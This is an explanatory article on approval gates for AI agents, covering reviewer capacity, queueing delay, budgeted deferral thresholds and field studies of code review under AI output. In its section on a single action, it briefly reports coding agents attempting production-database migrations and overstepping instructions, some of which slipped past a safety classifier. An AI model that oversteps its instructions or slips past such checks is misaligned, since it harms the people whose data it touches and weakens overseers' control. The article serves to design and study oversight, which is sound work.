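# Reviewer capacity, queueing delay and deferral under a budget for AI agents

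## How an approval gate works and what it asks of reviewers

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending payments. Some of these actions do damage that is slow or impossible to undo, so organisations often use an approval gate, a component that decides whether each proposed action runs at once or goes to a human first. Sending an action to a human is called a deferral, and the person who approves or rejects it is called a reviewer.

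Pausing an agent takes a few lines of code, but reviewing its action takes a person's working time, which runs short once agents produce more requests than people can read. Two bodies of theory can help decide how to use that time. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer, which goes back to at least 1970, covers which cases are worth passing to a reviewer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers what happens when too many cases arrive at once.

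A gate is one of several ways to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and checked its output afterwards. They rarely watched it work, which matters for actions with immediate effects, such as deleting a table, because a check afterwards comes too late to prevent them. A gate stops the action before it takes effect, even if nobody is watching.

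### One action, from proposal to decision

Suppose a company's customer database holds duplicate records and a developer asks a coding agent to remove them. The agent reads the table definitions, writes a script that picks out the duplicates, and proposes to run it on the live production database. Agents sometimes get such tasks wrong. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database among past incidents with its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates deleting rows from such a database a 7 on a harm scale of 0 to 10.

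Most of the agent's actions need no judgement. According to Anthropic, Claude Code allows file reads and searches because they are on a fixed list of safe tools, and edits inside the project folder because version control can reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a model that judges whether the action is dangerous. The agent can therefore read the definitions and write the script freely, and the classifier is first used when the agent proposes to run it. An action that reaches the classifier is a gated action.

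In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a gate for coding agents that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, a language model scores the ambiguous ones, and actions below a cutoff run. The scores have no unit, so they can't be compared with a reviewer's time. To make that comparison, the gate needs the value of review, which is the expected loss avoided by reviewing an action instead of executing it unreviewed. If the script has a 2% chance of deleting real customers and the repair would cost $2,000, running it unreviewed carries an expected loss of $40. The value of review is also $40 if a reviewer would always catch the mistake. The gate defers an action to a reviewer when the value of review is above its deferral threshold, so it would defer the script at a threshold of $10.

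Scoring errors either create needless work for people or let dangerous actions through. Anthropic's classifier has a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Claude Code usually returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer route, and brings in a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms would add much more to reviewers' workload if a gate sent them every flagged action. They would receive 85 needless requests per thousand harmless actions with the filter alone, and four with both stages.

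The deferred script now joins the backlog, the set of requests that agents have submitted and nobody has decided yet. LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. Runs built with OpenAI's tools also pause until someone approves or rejects the call, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes resuming later from the same saved state. Keeping a saved state takes almost no resources, but the duplicates are still in the database, and any work meant to follow the clean-up can't start.

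When a careful reviewer opens the request, they read the script, check how many rows it would delete and whether a recent backup exists, and consider whether the developer's instruction covered deletion. Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses suggests that this last check deserves the most attention. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. The time the reviewer spends on the request is the service time. If the script waited 12 minutes and the review took three, the response time was 15 minutes. The script runs if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise the agent has to find another way, perhaps by marking the duplicates for a human to delete.

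### The fixed-cost rule

The textbook rule for when to ask comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best way for a classifier to "reject" a case (give no answer) and related its error rate to how often it rejects. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in general form. Let r(x) be the expected loss of the classifier's best answer to case x, and let ε be a fixed loss for every rejection. The classifier should answer when r(x) < ε and reject when r(x) > ε, and it can do either when the two are equal.

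Choosing the smaller of r(x) and ε for each case minimizes total expected cost, because the total is a sum with one term per case and the decision on one case doesn't change the term for another. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection a cost of 0.2. The classifier answers when either class has a probability above 0.8 and rejects the case otherwise.

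In this setup, a rejected case incurs a fixed penalty of ε and nobody receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) sent the case to a human decision-maker and called the resulting problem learning to defer. They replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that this person would incur on that case. In their example, a model is bad at recognising non-pigmented melanoma but the doctor is worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They also proved that learning to defer is equivalent to the older problem of rejection at a fixed penalty when the human's loss is the same on every case, as with an expert who never errs.

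In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that when all errors carry the same penalty, it is optimal to defer if the classifier is no more likely to be right than the expert. They note that a penalty for the query itself is easy to add. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does this by setting the penalty for deferring to α times the expert's error plus a constant β for consulting the expert.

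Translated to an approval gate, the rule is to defer an action when

L − L′ > c

where L is the expected loss if the action runs unreviewed, L′ is the expected loss that remains after review, and c is the cost of asking. The left side is the value of review and c is the deferral threshold. A reviewer who misses one bad script in four leaves $10 of the original $40 in place, so the review is worth $30. If asking costs $3, the gate should ask.

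It's a good rule, but it rests on two assumptions that don't appear in its formula. The first is that a reviewer is always free. The cost c covers the asking and the reading, but not the wait when the only reviewer is busy. Turan says the field falsely assumes that the people overseeing agents are always available and always reliable. The second assumption is that the terms of the sum in the short argument above are independent. A deferral occupies the reviewer for three minutes and makes every request behind it wait three minutes longer, so deferring the script raises the cost of asking about somebody else's payment.

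Turan's experiment assigns a penalty of 50 for letting a forbidden action run and 1 for sending a safe action to a reviewer. On those two figures alone, a gate should escalate any action with more than a one-in-fifty chance of being forbidden. On his 125 test actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty escalated almost everything, though the set leans heavily towards hard cases and Turan says that the 50-to-1 ratio drives the result. But the calculation would set no limit on requests, even at five hundred a day, because the penalty for each unnecessary one stays the same however many the reviewer has already received.

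In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) keep the comparison but replace c with the marginal cost of deferral, because they consider the cost "state dependent rather than fixed". The marginal cost is the cost of the review itself plus the expected future cost of having one more request in the queue. In their simulations, a policy that ignores the queue does just as well if experts clear every deferred question before the next can arrive. The fixed-cost rule is therefore safe for a gate that defers a handful of actions a day to a reviewer with little other work.

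### Three ways in which review runs short

"Limited review" can mean a cap on the number of reviews, a delay before each answer, or less careful reading, and each problem has a different remedy.

A review budget caps the number or total time of reviews in a period. A manager might allow 40 reviews a day, for example. Asking about one action then means that another runs unread, however quickly the reviewer works. Franc and colleagues solve a closely related problem, in which a classifier must decide at least a given share of cases itself and keep its expected loss on them as low as possible. The best strategy is again a cutoff on expected loss, but here the required share sets the cutoff, so nobody has to assign a loss to asking.

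Every deferred action is still reviewed, but late, and the harm comes from the task stalling while it waits. A cap on daily requests does little to prevent this if half of them arrive between nine and ten.

Reviewers can become less careful while the number and speed of their reviews still look healthy. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that a dashboard of response times would not have shown.

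Easing one limit on review can make another worse. A reviewer who cuts the reading time from three minutes to one clears the backlog three times as fast but probably reads less carefully. If reviews are capped at forty to protect the reviewer's attention, the forty-first risky action goes through without review. An organisation that tracks only response time can improve it by letting the quality of its reviews fall.

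### The running example

All the calculations use the same example, in which a company runs one or more coding agents whose gated actions go to a small group of reviewers. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a real organisation.

| Quantity | Value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gated actions | 20 an hour per agent | Each agent brings an action to the gate every three minutes on average, at irregular moments. |
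| Value of review | Exponential distribution, mean $10 | Most actions risk little and a few risk a lot, and the gate estimates each one correctly. |
| Service time | 3 minutes on average | A reviewer who never idles decides 20 requests an hour, some quickly and some slowly. |
| Holding cost | $60 an hour per request | A stalled task costs $1 for every minute from submission to decision, including the minutes of the review itself. |
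| The agent's other tasks | Continue | A request holds up only its own task, so new requests keep arriving however long the backlog grows. |
| Effect of a review | Removes the whole loss | The reviewer stops every harmful action and approves every harmless one. |

Reviewers' wages are left out because the company pays them whether or not requests come in. The value of review is assumed, for convenience, to follow an exponential distribution. The share of actions whose value of review exceeds t dollars is then e^(−t/10), which gives 74% above $3, 37% above $10 and 5% above $30. Values above $100 occur about once in 22,000 actions under this assumption, but they are probably more common at a company whose agents can reach its production database.

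Assuming that estimates are correct is also generous. When Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, one persona called 87 of them safe and another 45. Saketos and colleagues also assume a perfect reviewer, an expert who always gives the right answer. If agents stopped at each deferral, each could have only one request outstanding, so the backlog could never exceed the number of agents. That limit doesn't apply when agents work on several tasks at once.

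With one agent, one reviewer and the fixed-cost rule, a free reviewer answers in three minutes, so asking costs $3 and the threshold is $3. The gate defers 20 × e^(−0.3), or 14.8 actions an hour. Their average value is $13, because with an exponential distribution the average excess over any threshold is again $10. Review then avoids about $193 of the $200 that the agent's actions would otherwise lose each hour. The reviewer is busy for 44 minutes of the hour, and this reading time alone adds about $44 an hour in holding cost. But roughly three requests in four have to wait because the reviewer is busy with another. If service times also follow an exponential distribution, the average response time is between 11 and 12 minutes, so the average deferral costs more than $11 in delay, compared with the $3 assumed in the rule. Total holding cost is about $170 an hour, which uses up most of what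 review saves. If a second agent shares the same reviewer and the threshold stays at $3, the gate defers 29.6 actions an hour. These take 89 minutes to read, so the backlog grows by nearly ten requests every hour.

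## Field measurements of AI output and human review

In the running example, adding a second agent gives the reviewer more requests than one person can read. Many software companies have been in a similar position since AI tools began writing much of their code. GitHub and similar services record the time of every proposed change, comment and approval, so researchers can compare a company's review work before and after it adopted AI.

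These records are about pull requests, which are finished sets of code changes that authors submit for checking before the team merges them into the shared codebase. Merging a pull request that contains the clean-up script from the previous section deletes nothing until somebody runs the script. By contrast, when an agent asks for approval to run the script, it has stopped partway through its task, and the script runs as soon as a reviewer approves. Pull requests also wait for hours or days while their authors do other work, and reviewers can comment on them and send them back several times, whereas an approval request usually needs only a yes or a no.

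The delays measured for pull requests therefore can't be used as estimates of delays at an approval gate. But both kinds of review depend on a limited number of people who can judge the work, so the studies are a good guide to what organisations do when those people run out of time.

### One company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

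To estimate the effect of AI on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Developers started at different times, so the comparison can remove the effect of anything that happened to everyone at once, such as a holiday or the announcement of the goal.

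The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise was company-wide, and the main estimate is that AI increased an individual developer's pull requests by a factor of 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because the average gain over all months after adoption ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

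The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human review also became thinner. He and colleagues separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, which have none. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, and silent approvals stayed at roughly half. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

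| What happened to the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were silent approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The data don't show whether reviewers who approved silently had read the code closely and found nothing to say, or had approved it with little or no reading.

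### How the delays rose and then fell

He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved piece of code to the moment the pull request was merged or closed, which includes some writing time as well as review. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten pull requests finished, rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and fell in early 2026.

Changes that received a commented human review were slower. Their 90th percentile was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have thought the problem was going away. Over the same period, the share of merged changes that received such a review fell from a peak of about 48% to about 21%. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, not by reviewing each change faster.

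They also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, the AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human response and, after that response, took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. These differences are only correlations, because the comparison relies on the company's own label to identify AI-written changes, and the labelled changes may be more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

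The extra time after the first response includes the reviewer's reading, the author's replies and further waits in between, so it isn't a service time in the queueing-theory sense. A company could cut it without adding reviewers by getting authors to answer comments sooner.

### Whether quality fell

He and colleagues found little visible trouble when more changes got past human reviewers, though trouble would be expected if reviewers had been stopping many bad changes. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository. They were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general.

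These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the change. The count doesn't include outages, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall simply because the total grows, and reverts per developer did rise, though more slowly than pull requests.

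The company let more changes through without deferring them to a person. Reverts may have stayed flat because it skipped review only where review had little value, or because the losses went unrecorded or hadn't occurred yet. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so it can't establish whether the company's response was sensible.

The evidence behind the figures on review is also weaker than the evidence behind those on output. The review figures come from one company over time, with no comparison company, so they describe what happened as AI use grew but don't isolate its effect. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories, and He and colleagues treat its output gains as an upper bound for the industry.

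### Hundreds of firms, and a different response

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering work. The data combine GitHub activity with calendars and tickets from Jira, a task tracker. Their method resembles that of He and colleagues but compares firms instead of individual developers. They look at how each firm changed after adopting AI agents and use differences in adoption dates to separate that change from general trends. They conclude that code review is the bottleneck that stops much of the extra code from becoming extra software.

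The paper has had several versions, and the reported figures differ. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) covers an earlier version with more than 700 firms and data to March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the 14 November version, which has 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and data to August.

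| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | Earlier version, from Infobae | November version, from Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work | No significant change in completed feature tickets | +13.7% in resolved Jira issues, borderline significance |
| Time in review | +49%, from submission to merging | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
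| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Review effort | +14% in the share of staff who review | +43.4% in review labour |

Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that the earlier increase in time was from 7.03 to 10.48 days, which matches the 49%. Some rows measure slightly different things in each column, so not every difference between the columns is a change in the result. In both versions, output grew faster than finished work, and review took about 50% longer.

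In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then took 58.5% longer. A backlog alone should have lengthened only the wait, so the longer reviews suggest that the changes had become harder to approve. The earlier version supports this: the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled. More requests and longer reviews both raise utilisation, the share of reviewers' time that incoming work would fill. The queueing models in a later section predict long delays when utilisation rises.

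Unlike the company that He and colleagues studied, these firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Coding labour fell by 22.7% as review labour rose. About 80% of the firms had an AI review tool by March 2026, but according to Infobae, AI took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, compared with 84% at the company that wanted to double its output. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

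Woodruff's correction seems right for the average firm in the data, but it should be treated with some caution. As he points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably better organised than most, and Jira bug reports are a poor measure of outages. It also matters whether people or AI wrote the extra review comments. Woodruff and colleagues excluded automated comments, which made up about half of all comments at their company. In Chen and Stratton's earlier data, AI wrote 23% of review comments. If their count of comments per pull request includes those, comments from human reviewers may have risen much less than the reported increase.

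Firms decide when to adopt agents, and if a firm reorganises its engineering department in the same month, the method counts both changes together. By the end of the earlier data, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, which leaves few firms without them for comparison in the most recent months. The working paper has not yet passed peer review.

In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. If that familiarity is necessary, companies can't add capacity just by hiring reviewers, because a new hire can't judge the next request in a common queue as well as a colleague who has worked on that part of the system. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that outages from AI-generated code had led the engineer's company to require senior approval for all of it, which sends still more work to the people who are hardest to replace.

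Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements, but they give a sense of how much pressure there will be to make review faster.

### How much extra code can achieve when people are the limit

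Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between coding activity and released software. They also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, while total usage did not rise. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it.

They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra AI effort without extra people achieves nothing. In the standard formula for a constant elasticity, with A for AI effort, H for human effort and equal weights chosen for illustration, output is

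(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. The exact limit depends on the weights, but there is always a limit when the elasticity is this low. The estimate covers all the human work that goes into a release, including deciding what to build, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from review.

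### Agents that submit work by themselves

Most of the pull requests that He and colleagues labelled AI-written passed through a developer who had asked for the work and wanted it merged, whereas an agent that works alone has nobody to chase the reviewer. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software development, studied 2.7 million pull requests from 83,000 developers in 253 organisations. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, changes made by agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In the weaker organisations, 37% of agents' pull requests were merged in that time.

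LinearB's delay is far bigger than the 15% at He and colleagues' company. One likely reason is that, according to ETN, agents' changes often lack a clear owner to see them through review. The comparisons also differ, because He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author, while LinearB's figure appears to be a plain comparison between groups, and agents may be given different tasks than people are. LinearB also sells a product meant to fix the problem it measured. Still, even a difference half as large would matter for approval requests, because an agent waiting for approval also can't go to a reviewer in person to ask for a decision.

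Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower still for automated fleet accounts, through which groups of agents submit work. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers' attention is not keeping up with the volume.

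Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, though. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the number of files it touched stayed about the same, which may mean that AI writes wordier code. A reviewer who leaves the same number of comments on each pull request will then leave fewer per line. In Chen and Stratton's November version, by contrast, dividing the rise in comments by the rise in lines gives roughly 30% more comments per line. Some of those comments could be automated, but the contrast makes it hard to claim that reviewers everywhere are paying less attention.

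People who direct many agents at once have also described their work. In a post cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage where people step in only for exceptions. He says the company is pushing towards the next stage, in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by other agents. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. These accounts come from unusually enthusiastic users, and they don't establish how many agents one person can supervise well or how long each agent waits when it needs that person.

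Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often people intervene in agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues object that an intervention doesn't show whether the person understood the code or was just reacting to a failed result. The figures are also hard to use for planning review capacity, because a low intervention rate could come from agents that rarely need help or from supervisors who are too busy to notice when agents need it.

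### What an organisation would have to record at its own gate

He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton, and LinearB all timed the review of finished code, not the approval of an agent's request to run a command, delete a record or send a payment. Their results support the expectation that more AI output leads to longer waits or less human review, but they can't be used to estimate whether an approval request takes two minutes or two hours.

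An organisation can measure its own review times by recording when the agent submits each request, when a reviewer opens it and when they decide. The time from submission to opening is the wait, and the time from opening to decision is roughly the service time, provided the reviewer doesn't leave the request open while doing something else. These two times and the number of requests per hour are enough for the calculations in the later sections.

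The measured wait should end only when a human opens the request. For this reason, He and colleagues had to ignore automated responses, because bots that reply within seconds would have made the wait for a first review look negligible. Requests that software approves also need a separate average. If software approves half of all requests instantly and the other half wait 12 minutes for a person, the combined average is six minutes, which is half the actual wait for a person.

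## Choosing which actions to defer under a fixed review budget

Once an organisation knows how long its reviews take, it can decide how many to allow. Suppose the company in the running example now has four agents, which together send the gate 80 actions an hour, and its manager allows 12 reviews an hour. At three minutes each, these take 36 minutes of one reviewer's hour and leave the rest for other work. Under the $3 threshold from the fixed-cost rule, this reviewer would receive 59 requests an hour, so the gate has to be much more selective.

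Requests can still queue under a cap, but leaving out delay at first makes it easier to see which actions should get the 12 reviews.

### Ranking by value of review

Write vᵢ for the value of reviewing action i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the gate defers the action and 0 if the action runs unreviewed. The problem is to

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ 12

A gate with access to all 80 actions before choosing would sort them by value of review and defer the top 12. No other choice avoids more loss, because swapping one of the top 12 for a lower-ranked action cannot increase the total.

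A real gate receives actions one at a time, so it can't sort the full list before deciding. It needs a threshold, which comes from replacing the cap on deferrals with a price. Suppose the gate can defer any number of actions at a price of λ dollars each. It then maximises Σ (vᵢ − λ)xᵢ. Each term involves only one action, so the gate should defer action i whenever vᵢ > λ. At a price of zero it would defer everything. Raising the price reduces the number of deferrals, and the right price is the one that leaves exactly 12.

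The Lagrange multiplier of the cap, λ, equals both the deferral threshold and the value of one more review. A thirteenth review would go to the action most worth reviewing among those the gate currently lets through, and the value of reviewing it is just below λ.

In the running example, 12 reviews for 80 actions means deferring 15% of them. The share of actions worth more than λ is e^(−λ/10), so

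λ = −10 ln 0.15 ≈ $19

Reviewing the twelve deferred actions avoids an average loss of $29 each, or $348 of the $800 that the agents' actions would otherwise lose each hour. Twelve reviews chosen at random would avoid $120. Better selection can't recover the other $452 an hour, because the cap prevents further reviews. A thirteenth review would avoid almost $19 more, so the manager should raise the cap if three more minutes of a reviewer's time cost less than that.

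A cap can also be too high to affect which actions are deferred. With one agent and a cap of 16 reviews an hour, the same formula gives a threshold of $2.23, which is less than the $3 that asking costs. The gate should then keep the $3 threshold and leave one or two reviews unused, because deferring more actions to fill the quota would cost more than it saves.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a more general result for several people and models that divide a stream of tasks, where each must receive a fixed share in the long run. The best policy gives task x to the decision-maker a with the highest μₐ(x) − λₐ, where μₐ(x) is a's expected accuracy on that task and λₐ is an adjustment that holds a to its share. With one person and one model, this becomes a threshold on the difference in their expected accuracy. If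 the person is more accurate on every task, as the reviewer is in the running example, the person should get the tasks on which their lead is largest.

### Reviews of different lengths

When some reviews take much longer than others, it is better to set the budget in minutes. If sᵢ is the service time of request i and S is the time available, the constraint becomes Σ sᵢxᵢ ≤ S. The threshold λ now applies to value per minute, so the gate should defer an action when vᵢ/sᵢ > λ.

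Ranking actions by risk alone fails because it ignores how long each review takes. Suppose reviewing a long migration script would avoid an expected loss of $40 and take 12 minutes, while reviewing a payment would avoid $25 and take three. A ranking by risk puts the script first, but reviewing it avoids only $3.33 of expected loss per minute, compared with $8.33 for the payment. In 12 minutes, the reviewer could instead decide four ordinary requests worth at least $19 each, which comes to $76, or about $6.30 a minute. Only the payment exceeds that rate, so it is the only one of the two worth reviewing.

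Stopping a $25 action while letting a $40 one run is still the right use of review time, though it will look wrong to anyone who reads the gate's log. The result is also a reason to ask the agent for a script that takes less time to check. If the $40 script took five minutes to check, reviewing it would yield $8 a minute, and it would qualify for review.

Ranking by value per minute can give a poor result when little time is left. If the reviewer has exactly 12 minutes left and these are the only two requests, the reviewer following the ranking checks the payment first and has too little time for the script, so the company avoids $25 of loss instead of $40. Finding the best combination is a knapsack problem, which is computationally hard in general. But the ranking's shortfall from the best combination is never more than the value of the first request that doesn't fit, which is a small part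 of the total when the budget covers dozens of reviews.

### Average caps and hard caps

A budget of twelve reviews an hour can be an average or a strict limit. A fixed threshold of $19 keeps to the budget only on average. If actions arrive independently, the number deferred in an hour follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The gate then sends more than 12 requests in 42% of hours, and 16 or more in about one hour in six.

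Under a hard cap of 12 reviews an hour, the thirteenth action that needs review must run unreviewed, wait for the next hour or be refused. If it runs unreviewed, the gate has to save reviews for more dangerous actions that may come later, because it can't take back a review it has used. With a threshold of $3, it would use all 12 reviews in about 12 minutes, and every action in the other 48 minutes would run unreviewed.

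To decide how much to save, let V(k, n) be the most loss that the gate can expect to avoid with k reviews left and n more actions expected before the hour ends. If it defers an action worth v, it gains v and goes on with k − 1 reviews. If it lets the action run, it keeps all k. It should therefore defer when

v > V(k, n) − V(k − 1, n)

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold. It is what the gate would lose later by having one review fewer.

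For the exponential values of the running example, V has an exact formula. Each expected arrival adds 10e^(−θ/10) dollars to V, where θ is the current threshold, because that is the average amount by which a new action exceeds it (counting zero when it falls short). Solving this equation for one review, then two, and so on gives

V(k, n) = 10 ln(1 + n + n²/2! + … + nᵏ/k!)

With a single review left, the threshold is 10 ln(1 + n). Four agents bring 80 actions an hour, which gives these thresholds:

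| Time left in the hour | 12 reviews left | 6 left | 3 left | 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $19 | $26 | $33 | $44 |
| 30 minutes | $12 | $19 | $26 | $37 |
| 15 minutes | $6 | $13 | $20 | $30 |
| 5 minutes | $0.20 | $4 | $10 | $20 |

A gate that uses its reviews at an even pace keeps a threshold of $19 or $20 for the whole hour. If a burst of risky actions uses up half of the reviews in the first few minutes, the threshold rises to about $26. If the gate still has all 12 reviews with five minutes left, almost any action qualifies because unused reviews are worth nothing after the hour ends, though the threshold never falls below the $3 cost of asking.

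The next table compares the loss that different rules avoid in an average hour.

| Rule | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|
| $3 threshold until 12 reviews are used | $156 |
| $19 threshold until 12 reviews are used | $308 |
| Moving threshold, hard cap of 12 | $328 |
| Best 12, chosen after seeing the whole hour | $343 |
| $19 threshold, with 12 as an average only | $348 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting the threshold at roughly the right level. Moving it during the hour adds about $20 more. A longer budget period does nearly as well. With a hard cap of 96 reviews per eight-hour day, the best moving threshold avoids about $344 an hour. But a daily cap allows 30 requests to reach the reviewer in the same hour, and the next section shows how quickly waits then grow.

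A team that doesn't want to solve for V can recalculate the average-cap threshold from whatever remains, as −10 ln(k/n). At the start of the hour this gives $18.97, compared with $19.11 for the exact rule. *Bayesian Online Multiple Testing* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a stream of experiments in which each result must be accepted or dismissed at once, under an error budget that refills at random and must never be overdrawn. Several well-known recalculating rules did badly in this setting because they relied too heavily on future refills and spent the budget when it was already low. Holding back a small reserve, which needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, fixed this. The paper proves the benefit for arrivals of a limited number of types. If reviewers become free at unpredictable times, a review budget refills in a similar way, so a gate should probably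 keep a review or two in reserve.

The timing problem also affects agents that learn when to ask for help. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) describes training a language-model agent that may request help only a set number of times. The agent uses up its requests early if the training reward for asking is too high, and stops asking if the reward is too low.

### Learning the price during use

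The calculations so far assume that the gate knows how valuable future actions will be. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its problem, T decisions arrive one at a time. For each, the system can use a model, which takes nothing from a total budget B, or consult a human, which uses some of it. At the start, the system doesn't know which cases the human handles better or how much of the budget a consultation will use.

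Their algorithm defers a case when the estimated gain from consulting the human exceeds the estimated cost multiplied by a price. This price, which plays the same role as λ per minute, rises after a decision that costs more than the average allowance of B/T and falls after one that costs less. The estimates are deliberately optimistic so that the system consults the human on unfamiliar kinds of case and learns from the result. The algorithm stops deferring once the budget is almost gone.

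Reid and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best fixed policy, which knows everything in advance and has to meet the budget only on average. This standard is demanding because that policy does at least as well as any policy under the hard cap. They guarantee that the algorithm's total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, T, so the shortfall per decision shrinks over time. But the guarantee requires a budget larger than about √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of features that describe a case. With one feature and the 640 actions that four agents produce in an eight-hour day, that minimum is about 127, which exceeds a daily cap of 96. The condition leaves out constants, so it gives only an order of magnitude, but it suggests that a gate shouldn't relearn its price from scratch every day.

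Reid and colleagues also tested their deferral system on recorded human work. In one dataset, 396 people each solved ten knapsack puzzles. For each puzzle, the system could use a person's answer or that of a simple algorithm, which scored about the same as people on average but did well on different puzzles. When the system consulted a person, the time that person had spent counted against the budget. With unlimited time, the system beat both people and the simple algorithm working alone. When the budget fell to a half or a quarter, it dropped further behind the ideal policy, partly because it had fewer consultations to learn from.

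The second dataset held 28,997 classifications of distorted images by 145 people. Here the system did much worse with the tightest budget and the weaker of two image models. Many people took far longer than the median, and the system couldn't predict who would. Ranking by value per minute depends on this prediction. An organisation that can't predict which reviews will take long should expect little benefit from ranking this way, and could rank by value alone.

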